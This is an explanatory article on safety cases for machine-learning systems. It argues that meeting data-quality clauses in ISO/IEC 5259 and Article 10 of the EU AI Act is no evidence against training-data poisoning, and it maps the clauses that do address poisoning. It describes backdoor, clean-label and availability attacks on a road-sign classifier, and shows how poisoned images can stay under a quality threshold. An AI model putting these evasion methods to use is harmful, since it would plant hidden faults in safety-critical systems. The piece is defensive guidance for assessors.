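# Data-quality compliance as evidence against training-data poisoning in safety cases

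## Safety cases, data quality and data poisoning

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards or regulations require one. Assurance case is the wider term for any argument of this kind, including one that a system is secure.

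When a system contains a machine-learning model, part of its safety case concerns the model's training data. Developers usually support that part by showing that the data meet a data-quality clause, which is a requirement in a standard, regulation or method that data have properties such as accuracy, completeness, representativeness or balance. This result, called conformity, shows only that the data meet the stated requirement. It is not evidence that the data are free of poisoning, which is deliberate tampering meant to make the trained model misbehave.

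### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case makes a top-level claim, for instance that a driverless car will stop at stop signs, and supports it with evidence such as test reports, analyses and inspection records. The argument connects the two by breaking the claim into smaller and smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a particular document to support it. A developer can have excellent evidence and still have a bad safety case, because evidence supports only the claims it is relevant to, and someone has to work out which those are.

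Many engineers draw this structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements. The examples below come from an invented safety case for a car's road-sign classifier.

| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The classifier recognises stop signs in time for the car to stop |
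| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | Argue separately over missed signs and false detections |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Label-accuracy report for the training images |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim | Public roads in the United Kingdom |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The hazard analysis found every credible hazard |
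| Justification | The author's reason for a claim or strategy | An industry standard permits this way of dividing the argument |

Arrows join the elements. An author who draws two smaller goals under a larger one asserts that, if both are true, they are enough to establish the larger. Drawing an arrow from a goal down to a solution asserts that the evidence is enough to establish the goal. GSN provides no way to test these assertions, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club warns users that writing an argument in the notation does not establish its truth. The diagram does let a doubtful reader point to a specific arrow and ask why it should hold.

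Assumptions and justifications are easy to confuse because both are ovals. An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element the author attaches it to. A justification explains why the author chose a claim or strategy but does not change its meaning.

A clearly laid-out safety argument can still link evidence to the wrong claim. According to the summary in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, counts an argument as valid when evidence supports all its claims and the evidence itself rests on factual, objective data. Suppose an author cites a truthful report on label accuracy as evidence that nobody has poisoned the data. Because the report is factual and the claim has a document attached, a hurried reviewer may tick off both conditions without noticing that the report bears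 on a different claim.

### Why training data appear in the argument

In ordinary safety-related software, engineers refine a requirement on the whole system until a programmer can turn it into code without guessing. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, follow this process for an imaginary drone that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip. One level below that requirement, the software must classify the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed from its acceleration, height and airspeed. In conventional code, the next level down would contain formulas for identifying each status, such as the vertical acceleration and height that indicate a landing. For a neural network, labelled recordings of landings replace these formulas, and the learning algorithm works out a rule from them. Banks and Ashmore therefore treat the training data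 as an abstract form of low-level requirements, and hold that any safety argument about the software's behaviour has to cover that data.

Paterson and colleagues work through an example that starts from the hazard of a car missing a stop sign. From this they derive a requirement that the detector correctly find any stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. They then derive requirements for the data. Rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign can all upset the detector, so the data must include every feasible combination of them. A count shows too few images with heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. Under the paper's method, AMLAS, the developers then argue in the safety case that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

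A gap in the images is therefore a gap in what the developers have specified, which is why the safety case covers data quality. Anyone who can alter the images can also alter the specification, and programmers will not see the change in the code.

Banks and Ashmore name nine areas in which a safety argument needs confidence in the training data. One is correctness of form and meaning, and they want the checks on meaning to include tests for poisoning. They mention the source of the data and control over it separately from the nine. A broad enough notion of data quality can therefore cover tampering, but whether a particular clause does so depends on its wording.

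### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition, alteration or removal of training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In the classic example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 images of American traffic signs, classed as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, labelled the copies as speed limits, and trained a classifier on the result. A learning algorithm has no means of detecting false labels, so the classifier learned to label plain stop signs correctly and stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. On ordinary images it did about as well as a classifier trained on the original images.

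A planted behaviour like this is called a backdoor, and the yellow square is its trigger. Gu and colleagues define the attacker's aim by two conditions. The backdoored model must reach the accuracy that the buyer demands on a private set of test images, since otherwise the buyer rejects it. It must also give a different answer from an honestly trained model on every input that carries the trigger. The accuracy condition makes passing the buyer's test part of the design of the attack. In this scenario the attacker is a contractor who trains the model for the buyer and can tamper with more than the data. Someone who only supplies images has fewer ways to interfere, though the attack on the sign classifier did work through altered images and labels.

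Some poisoning is not hidden in this way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term availability poisoning for attacks that degrade a model's overall performance. In an early attack on spam filters, the attackers filled spam messages with long runs of words that occur in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail as well. Ordinary performance measures usually reveal such an attack because accuracy drops so far. A backdoor barely changes those measures because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger. Another kind of attack, targeted poisoning, changes the model's answer on a few inputs that the attacker has picked in advance.

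The images of stickered stop signs are wrongly labeled as speed limits. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, a human who looked at such samples would probably detect them. But an inspector has to open the right image, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), another survey, notes that wrong-label examples can evade manual inspection when developers gather data on a large scale.

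In clean-label poisoning, every altered example still carries a label that a human checker would call correct. With road signs, an attacker might take genuine photographs of speed-limit signs, alter them slightly so that the signs are harder for a model to learn, and add the yellow square. The label "speed limit" is still correct in every case, but the square is now an easier cue than the sign, so the model learns to associate the square with that label. It may then classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign.

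*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes poisoning attacks that are even harder to see in the data. In one, the attacker subtly modifies correctly labelled images so that the model's internal representation of them is close to that of images with the trigger. In another, for text, the poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger words.

Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than wrong-label ones, but Vassilev and colleagues regard them as the more realistic threat because many people can contribute data without controlling the labels. For example, an attacker can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, whose own tools then label it.

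### The mistaken inference

Written out, the mistake has three lines.

1. The training data meet the data-quality clause.
2. Data that meet the clause are sound.
3. So nobody has poisoned the training data.

The problem is the word "sound". *Fallacy Round-Up*, a chapter of a critical thinking textbook, defines equivocation as using a keyword in two or more senses where the argument seems to succeed only because the meaning shifts. Keeping to one meaning throughout the argument exposes the shift.

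If "sound" means accurate, complete and balanced to the degree that the clause requires, then data that meet the clause are sound almost by definition, but it no longer follows that they are free of poisoning. The speed-limit photographs with the yellow square are poisoned, but they still count as sound in this sense because their labels are correct and an attacker can supply them in the right numbers and weather conditions.

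If "sound" instead means free of deliberate manipulation, the conclusion follows, but line 2 becomes a substantial claim about what the clause's checks can detect. The same photographs are a counterexample to that claim for any clause that requires checks only on labels, numbers and coverage. An author who keeps line 2 has to support it separately, for instance by showing that the clause requires tests for tampering and that those tests work. Otherwise the safety case contains no argument for the integrity claim, which is that nobody has deliberately shaped the training data, at source or later, to change the model's behaviour.

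Most authors would probably leave line 2 unstated and use a phrase such as "the data are assured", which keeps readers from noticing the gap.

Bad reasoning gets into real safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases, a small sample, and found that fallacies were frequent enough to matter and followed common themes. Their taxonomy is for the developers who write safety arguments and the regulators and investigators who review them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club says independent assessors and certification authorities also need to understand assurance cases.

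Some of these readers know less about the data than others, so they have to rely more on a word like "sound". The developer knows what the label-accuracy report covers because it commissioned the report. An independent assessor may have only the diagram and the documents it cites, and an official at a certification body or a regulator may rely on the assessor's summary.

### Accident and adversary

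Data-quality checks are well suited to accidental defects, such as a box that a tired labeller drew in the wrong place, images from a fogged camera, or missing data from mountain roads that the survey team never drove. Some of these defects slip past every check, but none of them changes because a check exists. If inspectors only examine images from the first year of collection, accidental errors don't move to later years as a result, but an adversary who learns of the habit can put the poison there.

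Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* distinguishes Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident, from Satan's computer, where a hostile opponent makes the answers subtly wrong at the worst possible moment. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, but one of its examples fits data checks fairly well. Customers of some electricity companies buy a token in a shop and use it in a prepayment meter at home. The designers of one such system protected the value encoded in the token but forgot to protect the tariff. Although the protection on the value worked, people could produce tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per unit, which would run a meter almost for ever.

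Doing the same check twice does not help much either. *Schneider on Security* explains that replicating computers protects a system against independent faults, but an attack that compromises one copy would probably compromise the others if repeated. Two labellers working separately will likewise catch many of each other's slips, but both will approve a clean-label poisoned image because its label is correct.

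The distinction also matters after a failure. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, points out that unsafe behaviour can result from deliberate manipulation or arise without an attacker, for example through incomplete data. Investigators have to tell these causes apart to attribute a failure.

Quality checks can still catch clumsy attacks, such as mislabelled stop signs, which may be the best an attacker with little skill or poor access can manage. But some attackers may read the requirements first. Early backdoor attacks mostly relied on wrong labels, which inspectors could find, and researchers later built attacks that didn't need them. This research doesn't indicate how many real datasets have been poisoned, but it does show that an attack can be designed to pass a known check, and anyone can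 look up the data-quality clause of a published standard.

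## Reading what a data-quality clause requires

If the safety case identifies the clause, a reviewer can look it up as easily as an attacker can. The statement "The training data conform to ISO/IEC 5259" does not identify a clause, because ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of documents on data quality for analytics and machine learning. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the series jointly. ISO/IEC 5259-1 (2025) defines the series' vocabulary. Part 2 covers measures and reporting, Part 3 management requirements, Part 4 guidance on training and evaluation data, and Part 5 governance. A score for a particular dataset comes from Part 2, so that is the part to read first.

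### The characteristics in Part 2

The contents of Part 2, ISO/IEC 5259-2 (2024), list 23 characteristics in four groups. Inherent characteristics belong to the data themselves, and system-dependent characteristics belong to the computer system that holds the data.

| Group | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Inherent | Accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility, currentness |
| Inherent and system-dependent | Accessibility, compliance, efficiency, precision, traceability, understandability |
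| System-dependent | Availability, portability, recoverability |
| Additional | Auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity, timeliness |

Neither integrity nor confidentiality is among the 23. Part 2 builds on an older standard, ISO/IEC 25012, which has 15 characteristics for data in computer systems generally, and it keeps all of them except confidentiality. That omission makes little direct difference to poisoning, because confidentiality limits who can read the data, and someone who contributes images doesn't need to read the rest of the set. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice*, a 2025 survey that reproduces the ISO/IEC 25012 definitions, includes a note that confidentiality is an aspect of information security, together with availability and integrity. The older standard therefore mentions integrity as a security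 property but doesn't list it as a characteristic either.

A clause that doesn't mention tampering may still cover it through a characteristic with another name. To find out, the reviewer has to look at what people measure for each characteristic.

### From a characteristic to a score

The final draft of ISO/IEC 5259-2 (2024) distinguishes characteristics, measures and requirements. A characteristic is a category, such as accuracy. A measure is a variable whose value comes from measuring the data. A requirement adds acceptance criteria, which may be numerical or qualitative. The organisation that uses the data chooses the characteristics and measures. ISO/IEC 5259-2 builds on an older standard for measures, ISO/IEC 25024 (2015), which sets no grades or pass levels because these depend on the system and its users' needs. Conformity therefore tends to mean the data met a threshold the developer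 chose.

Most of the measures are ratios. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as A/B, where B is the number of items a requirement applies to and A is the number of those that meet it.

Suppose the team behind the road-sign classifier has 20,000 labelled images and requires a label accuracy of at least 0.99. Inspectors check every label and find 19,880 correct. The score is 19,880/20,000, or 0.994, so the data pass.

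Now suppose an attacker adds 100 clean-label images, each showing a speed-limit sign with a yellow square and correctly labeled. A and B both rise by 100, and the score becomes 19,980/20,100, or about 0.99403. It goes up slightly because the poisoned images are labeled more accurately, on average, than the rest.

Wrong-label images raise only B. If the attacker adds *n* stop signs labelled as speed limits, the score is 19,880/(20,000 + *n*), which stays at or above 0.99 until *n* exceeds 80. The data can pass with 80 poisoned images even though the inspectors marked every one of those labels as wrong. An inspector who looked through the errors might well notice all the yellow squares, but someone who sees only the score has no way to notice them.

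The ratio also doesn't specify how to decide whether an item is correct. Jung and colleagues criticise the ISO/IEC standards for this gap and wrote software that fills it for 20 measures. They tested the software by introducing errors into a 1,000-row table of hospital data. In one test, they replaced half the values in the affected columns with other values from the same column. The score for syntactic accuracy, which depends only on whether a value is on a list of permitted values, fell by 0.004. The score for semantic accuracy, for which a language model judged whether each value was true in its context, fell by 0.567.

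Syntactic accuracy would not detect a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, because "speed limit" is a permitted label. A certificate that reports an accuracy of 0.99 could refer to either measure, so it may not rule out even the crudest attack on the sign classifier.

Jung and colleagues placed these swaps at random, so their test shows how the measures respond to accidental errors. The software also learns what normal values look like from reference data that the user supplies as clean. If that data is already poisoned, the software may learn to treat the poisoned values as normal.

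### The characteristics nearest to integrity

Credibility, traceability and auditability come closest to the integrity claim, because they concern where data came from and what people did to them.

Under ISO/IEC 25012, data are credible to the degree that users regard them as true and believable. Credibility includes authenticity, which means the truthfulness of origins, attributions and commitments. Part 2 keeps the characteristic and has a measure called source credibility. Jung and colleagues list reference data and expert knowledge as its possible inputs, so someone has to decide which sources are credible. A good result would show that the developer trusts its sources and, if anyone tested authenticity, that the images really came from the named supplier, but not that the supplier or its contributors were honest. If a reputable picture agency accepts uploads from the public, its images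 have a truthful origin even if an uploader tampered with them.

ISO/IEC 25012 defines traceability as requiring an audit trail of access to the data and of changes to them. If an employee replaced 80 images, the trail should record all 80 replacements under that employee's name, which would help an investigator later. The data would still be traceable even if the new images were harmful, because the definition only requires that changes be recorded. A trail that begins when the developer receives the images also has no record of what happened to them earlier.

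Auditability belongs to the additional group, and its measures are audited records and auditable records. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute describes auditability as whether people can review and verify how others handled the data. A high share of audited records would show that someone examined most of the data, but not what the auditors looked for or what they found. An audit for privacy problems could raise the share as much as an audit for tampering.

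### A measured dataset and a certified process

Some certificates concern a process for managing data quality rather than a dataset. ISO/IEC 5259-3 (2024) contains requirements and guidance for such a process, and its published scope excludes detailed methods or metrics. ISO describes Part 3 as a foundation for quality assurance by a third party or by the organisation itself, and leaves security to other management standards with which an organisation can align it.

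A certificate for such a process can be good evidence that a company plans, checks and improves data quality in an orderly way. But it doesn't have to include a score for the sign images, and the company may have set itself low requirements. The certificate may also be older than the images.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, raises the same difficulty. Its data controls require the organisation to define and document data-quality requirements, ensure that the data meet them, and document a process for recording provenance, meaning where data came from and who handled them. The organisation writes the quality requirements itself and can omit a control if it justifies doing so. A reviewer given an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore needs to see which data controls the organisation applied and what requirements it wrote under them. The provenance records for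 this dataset may be useful evidence, but a process for keeping such records is not a substitute for them.

### Competing definitions of integrity

When a certificate or safety case uses the word "integrity", the reviewer has to find out which definition applies. ISO/IEC 27000 (2016), the vocabulary for a family of information-security standards, defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". The 2018 edition kept this wording, according to Fraunhofer's *Integrity*, a page of official definitions. The first definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, which includes ensuring its authenticity. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) describes integrity as the property that data are "correct, true and unaltered", and lists accuracy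 and completeness separately.

How much the same evidence proves depends heavily on which definition is used. Suppose a developer has a good label-accuracy report and a count showing no labels are missing.

| Source | Integrity means | What the two documents support |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27000 | Accuracy and completeness | Apparently all of it |
| NIST | Guarding against improper modification or destruction | None of it |
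| Safety-Critical Systems Club | Correct, true and unaltered | That the labels are correct |

ISO/IEC 27000 defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which lets an author turn a quality result into a security result without new evidence and without anyone having looked for an attacker. The label report and the count show that the data are accurate and complete, so by this definition the data have integrity. The standard also defines information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the author can then write that the data meet one of the three parts of information security.

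ISO/IEC 27000 has no entry for accuracy or completeness, so the author can borrow both meanings from a data-quality standard. Its definition of integrity makes more sense in its own setting, where an organisation preserves integrity against attack. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's glossary quotes an earlier wording from ISO 27001:2013, "protecting the accuracy and completeness of assets". The word "protecting" at least prompts a reader to ask what the protection is against. A British government definition in Fraunhofer's collection covers tampering explicitly, requiring both that information is accurate and complete and that nobody has changed it, accidentally or deliberately.

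Even the security definitions are weaker than the integrity claim. Several of the roughly two dozen wordings in NIST's entry require only that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since their creation. A developer can support that with a cryptographic checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. But an attacker can create poisoned images from scratch, and these meet the definition as long as nobody alters them afterwards.

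The wording "correct, true and unaltered" is stricter, but it may fail on a similar case. An attacker could stick a real yellow note on a real speed-limit sign and submit a photograph of it with the correct label. The photograph would be true and the file unaltered. Writing the integrity claim out in full, including the words "at source or later", is safer than relying on a single word.

One objective in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance addresses malicious data. Anyone claiming conformance with the guidance must identify and analyse unintended behaviour that results from such data, and produce a report. This is more than the measures in Part 2 require. However, the report would describe how the system might behave if the data were malicious, and would not be evidence that the data are clean.

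*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), by five engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, uses "integrity" in two different senses. It opens by calling dataset integrity fundamental to the safety of AI systems. One of its example requirements is for at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated "to ensure data integrity". In the test cases, a set of 11,000 images passes if all are annotated and fails if only 9,500 are. Integrity here means having enough images and no missing annotations. Later, when comparing public datasets, the paper defines integrity as controls against data corruption or processing errors.

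Both uses suit accidental defects, but neither covers poisoning. A poisoned set of 11,000 annotated images would pass the test. The other requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues discuss are about the number of test frames and how much of a pedestrian may be hidden from view. Their conclusion leaves protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorised modification to future research. A reader who takes only the phrase "dataset integrity" from the paper would miss this limit.

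### Poisoning as a data-quality problem

"Data quality" can reasonably be read more broadly. Poisoned data are bad data in any ordinary sense, and Banks and Ashmore wanted the checks on training data to include tests for poisoning. The broad reading is also supported by a statement of purpose on a page about Part 2 in a British catalogue of AI standards, AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC FDIS 5259-2* (2024). The statement, which has an ISO/IEC copyright date of 2022, describes another document, ISO/IEC TR 24028, as addressing data-quality challenges that include biased training data, data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

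No requirement follows from that statement. ISO/IEC TR 24028 is a technical report, a type of document that gives information but sets no requirements. It is also not among the normative references in Part 2 (ISO/IEC 5259-1, ISO/IEC 25024 and ISO/IEC 22989), whose content counts as part of the standard's own requirements. The published introduction to Part 2 lists incomplete, false and outdated data as problems but leaves out poisoning. "False" might cover a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, but not a clean-label image. Jung and colleagues list all the data-level measures in Part 2 and ISO/IEC 25024, and none measures tampering.

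Japan AISI's guidebook supports the broad reading more directly. It includes deliberate tampering or poisoning among the causes of low-quality data, and gives manipulated datasets as an example of data that lack credibility. However, to assess credibility it suggests checking whether the data's origins are verified and reputable, whether the developer has documented provenance, and whether the sources are peer-reviewed or authenticated. Poisoned images from the picture agency could pass all of these checks. The guidebook is not binding, and Japan AISI warns that using it does not guarantee conformity with any standard.

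Part 2 allows organisations to extend or modify its data-quality model, so a developer can make the broad reading a requirement by adding a characteristic for tampering, with its own tests and acceptance criteria. Conformity would then cover poisoning as far as those tests can detect it. Without such an addition, an author who cites Part 2 against poisoning is relying on what people often mean by "quality" rather than on anything the developer measured.

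### Questions to put to a certificate

The final draft of Part 2 describes a data quality report as a document that sets out the requirements, characteristics, measures and results, and assesses whether the data meet the requirements. A safety case that cites conformity should include this report or a similar one, not just the certificate. A reviewer can then ask five questions.

1. Which part of the standard does the certificate cover? Part 2 concerns measures of data and Part 3 concerns a management process. A certificate may instead cite EN ISO/IEC 5259-2:2025, but the text is the same, because the European standards bodies adopted Part 2 in 2025 without modification. Whether it carries any weight under the EU AI Act is a separate matter.

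2. Which characteristics did the developer choose, and which measure for each? A report on accuracy and balance has no bearing on credibility or traceability. "Accuracy" alone does not reveal whether anyone compared the labels with the images or only with a list of permitted labels.

3. What were the thresholds, and who set them? With a threshold of 0.99, the sign dataset had room for 80 further wrong labels. The reviewer should also ask whether the developer fixed the threshold before or after seeing the score.

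4. Which version of the dataset did they measure? Part 2 applies to raw data as well as processed data, and to training, validation and test sets alike. If the developers in Paterson and colleagues' example had measured the data before adding the synthetic images of heavy rain, the result would not cover those images. The certificate should identify the exact files, preferably by checksum, and the reviewer should confirm that the team trained the model on those files.

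5. Who measured the data, and how? The developer may have done it, or an outside laboratory, or a program. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Data Quality Evaluation Tool*, for example, rates image datasets against ISO/IEC 25012 and 25024. It compares overlapping annotations, uses image hashes to find duplicates and runs semantic tests for faulty annotations, then converts the results into ISO measures. A good score from the tool means that the images did well on those checks. Whether any of them would flag a correctly labelled speed-limit sign with a yellow square is something the reviewer would have to ask the people who ran it.

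## Finding the clauses that do address poisoning

A data quality report can cover all five of those questions well and still contain nothing about tampering. The law or standard behind the report may address tampering in a different clause, often one about cybersecurity. A developer who has met the quality clause may have done nothing about the tampering clause, so a reviewer should find that clause and ask for evidence that the developer has met it.

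### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, and others because Annex III lists their use. Annex III includes safety components in the management of road traffic. Suppose a company sells the road-sign classifier as part of a motorway control system, where it checks that overhead signs show the right speed limit. If the classifier counts as a safety component, the company has to meet both Article 10 and Article 15.

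The current text of Article 10, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers data governance. It requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The company also needs suitable practices for matters such as the data's origin, labelling, cleaning and possible biases. The article does not mention attacks, tampering or poisoning.

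Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the company must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)".

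Article 15 also separates accidents (paragraph 4) from attacks (paragraph 5). Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backup systems as one remedy. A backup classifier would help if a camera failed, but not if the company had trained both classifiers on the same poisoned images.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which traces sources of risk to individual paragraphs of the Act, makes the same division. It derives erroneous data from Article 10(3), inaccurate labels from Article 10(2) and data poisoning from Article 15(5). So the label-accuracy report and the counts of images in heavy rain are evidence for Article 10. The company needs other evidence for Article 15(5), such as the results of tests for poisoning.

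Even full compliance with Article 15(5) would not establish the integrity claim that nobody has deliberately shaped the data. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" arguably excludes an employee or a labelling contractor who has permission to change the images. "Where appropriate" lets the company argue that it did not need a particular measure. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, so it may not always be clear what compliance requires.

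### Whether "free of errors" covers poisoning

The company might reasonably reply that Article 10 already deals with poisoning, because poisoned data are not free of errors. Article 10(3) does not distinguish between causes of error, and a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is wrong whether a tired labeller or an attacker chose the label. Article 10(2) also requires practices for identifying shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance with the Regulation as a whole, which includes Article 15(5). Poisoned images that leave the classifier open to manipulation look like such a shortcoming.

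The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but do not impose obligations, also offer some support. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 67*, providers can meet the data-governance requirements by using third parties whose certified services include verification of "data set integrity". *Data requirements under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the German technical association VDE, describes the Act as treating the quality, integrity and traceability of data as fundamental. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) holds that compliance with Article 10 typically involves measures such as encryption and access controls, and access controls do make tampering harder.

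None of this helps the company much. Recital 67 does not define integrity, and a check of accuracy and completeness would satisfy the ISO/IEC 27000 definition. The recital also describes a service that providers may buy but do not have to. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* takes its security measures from the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and applies them where a system relies on personal data, but photographs of road signs may contain very little personal data. Access controls also do not stop a contributor from uploading poisoned photographs to a picture agency that sells the company its images.

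Security measures enter Article 10 directly only through its first paragraph, which refers to Article 4a(1). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, inserted that provision into the Act in July 2026. It requires that access to data be strictly controlled and documented. But it applies to special categories of personal data, such as health data, that a provider processes to detect and correct bias. These controls are meant to protect the people in the data from misuse of their information.

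The phrase "free of errors" is hardest to apply to clean-label poisoning. A photograph of a real speed-limit sign with a real yellow note on it has the correct label and shows the scene accurately. Even if the attacker altered the image digitally, the alteration alone can't make it erroneous, because Article 10 lists enrichment among the ordinary operations of data preparation and developers deliberately add synthetic rain to images. The qualification "to the best extent possible" may also allow some wrong labels, including the 80 mislabelled stop signs that fitted within the 0.99 threshold.

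The structure of the Act also counts against the broad reading. Article 15(5) names data poisoning, and Recital 76, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes it as a cyberattack that uses training data. Laws often overlap, so this doesn't prove that Article 10 excludes poisoning. The most plausible reading is probably that wrong-label poisoning can breach both articles, while clean-label poisoning clearly falls only under Article 15(5).

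In any case, the broad reading would not help the company's safety case. If "free of errors" means free of poisoning, the label-accuracy report no longer shows compliance with Article 10, and the company would need to test for poisoning under that article as well as under Article 15(5). It has to use the same meaning when it states the requirement and when it presents the evidence.

### What a presumption of conformity covers

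EU product law often lets a manufacturer show compliance by following a technical standard. The AI Act does this through a presumption of conformity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, or part of one, whose reference has appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

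A standard that covers only Article 10 therefore gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15(5), however thoroughly the company has applied it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each harmonised standard will come with an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. A reviewer should read this annex before accepting an argument that relies on the presumption.

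Article 42 adds three more rules, and the European Commission's *Article 42* page has the version in force since July 2026.

| Paragraph | What the provider has | What the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| 42(1) | Training and test data that reflect the setting where people will use the system | The relevant requirements of Article 10(4) |
| 42(2) | A certificate or statement of conformity from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme | The cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 that the certificate or statement covers |
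| 42(3) | Fulfilment of certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements | The cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 |

Under Article 42(1), if the company collected its photographs on the motorways where the system will operate, the system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4), which is about matching the data to their setting. The presumption does not cover the "free of errors" requirement in Article 10(3), let alone poisoning. An attacker who sticks yellow notes on signs along the same motorways and photographs them also produces data that reflect the setting.

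Recital 19 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 explains that Article 42(3) only makes an existing rule more visible, although the paragraph looks broader because it contains no phrase limiting it to what a certificate covers. Under the existing rule, a system complies with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements in so far as its declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. The European Commission's *Recital 77* adds that the risk assessment behind such a declaration should consider data poisoning. If a safety case relies on this route, the reviewer can ask for the risk assessment and check whether it covers the training data.

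The July 2026 changes contain another sign that the two subjects are separate. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications (their official substitutes), that cover all the requirements in the relevant section of the Act. That section includes both Article 10 and Article 15, so a dataset standard alone would not be enough.

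A presumption also differs from evidence in a safety case. It affects what a company has to prove to the authorities, but citing a standard in the Official Journal doesn't change how likely the images are to contain poison.

### The European standards

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards meant to support the Act, with separate documents for dataset quality, cybersecurity and quality management. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

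| Standard | Subject | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Still a draft in April |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Went out for comment in May, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers | Formal vote closed in June, not yet published or harmonised at that point |

Article 40's presumption of conformity depends on a standard being cited in the Official Journal, so a reviewer should check there instead of relying on the standard's title or number. European adoption of EN ISO/IEC 5259-2:2025 does not by itself create that presumption, but a company may still use the standard as part of its own demonstration of compliance.

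*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists prEN 18284 as the dataset standard and notes that it incorporates prEN 18283, a separate draft on bias, into its requirements. The paper lists the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, separately. A company that conforms to prEN 18284 might therefore have to do substantial work on bias as well and still have all of prEN 18282 left to implement.

The published scope of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* covers data poisoning in almost the same words as Article 15(5), and the objective given in its introduction is to support that paragraph. The draft has a clause on data poisoning, divided into measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. A later clause covers testing for resistance to poisoning, and another covers acceptance criteria. If a safety case cites the final version of this standard, the reviewer can ask for the test results and criteria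 that those clauses call for.

The introduction to prEN 18282 also states that it does not replace data governance requirements. Meeting the cybersecurity standard therefore does not establish compliance with the quality clause, just as meeting the quality clause does not rule out poisoning. For example, a training set could pass every test for poisoning and still contain no images of signs in heavy rain.

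The draft does not guarantee clean data either. It states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and it lets a provider use alternative measures, if the provider justifies them, where particular techniques are not reasonably attainable. Conventional cybersecurity is outside its scope, so if an intruder could reach the image store through an unpatched server, evidence that someone has fixed the server would have to come from elsewhere.

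The CEN-CENELEC draft also takes its definition of integrity from ISO/IEC 27000, so an author could again present the label-accuracy report and the count of missing labels as proof of integrity, this time citing an AI cybersecurity standard. The clauses on poisoning require much more, so the reviewer should look at what the company did under them rather than at the definition.

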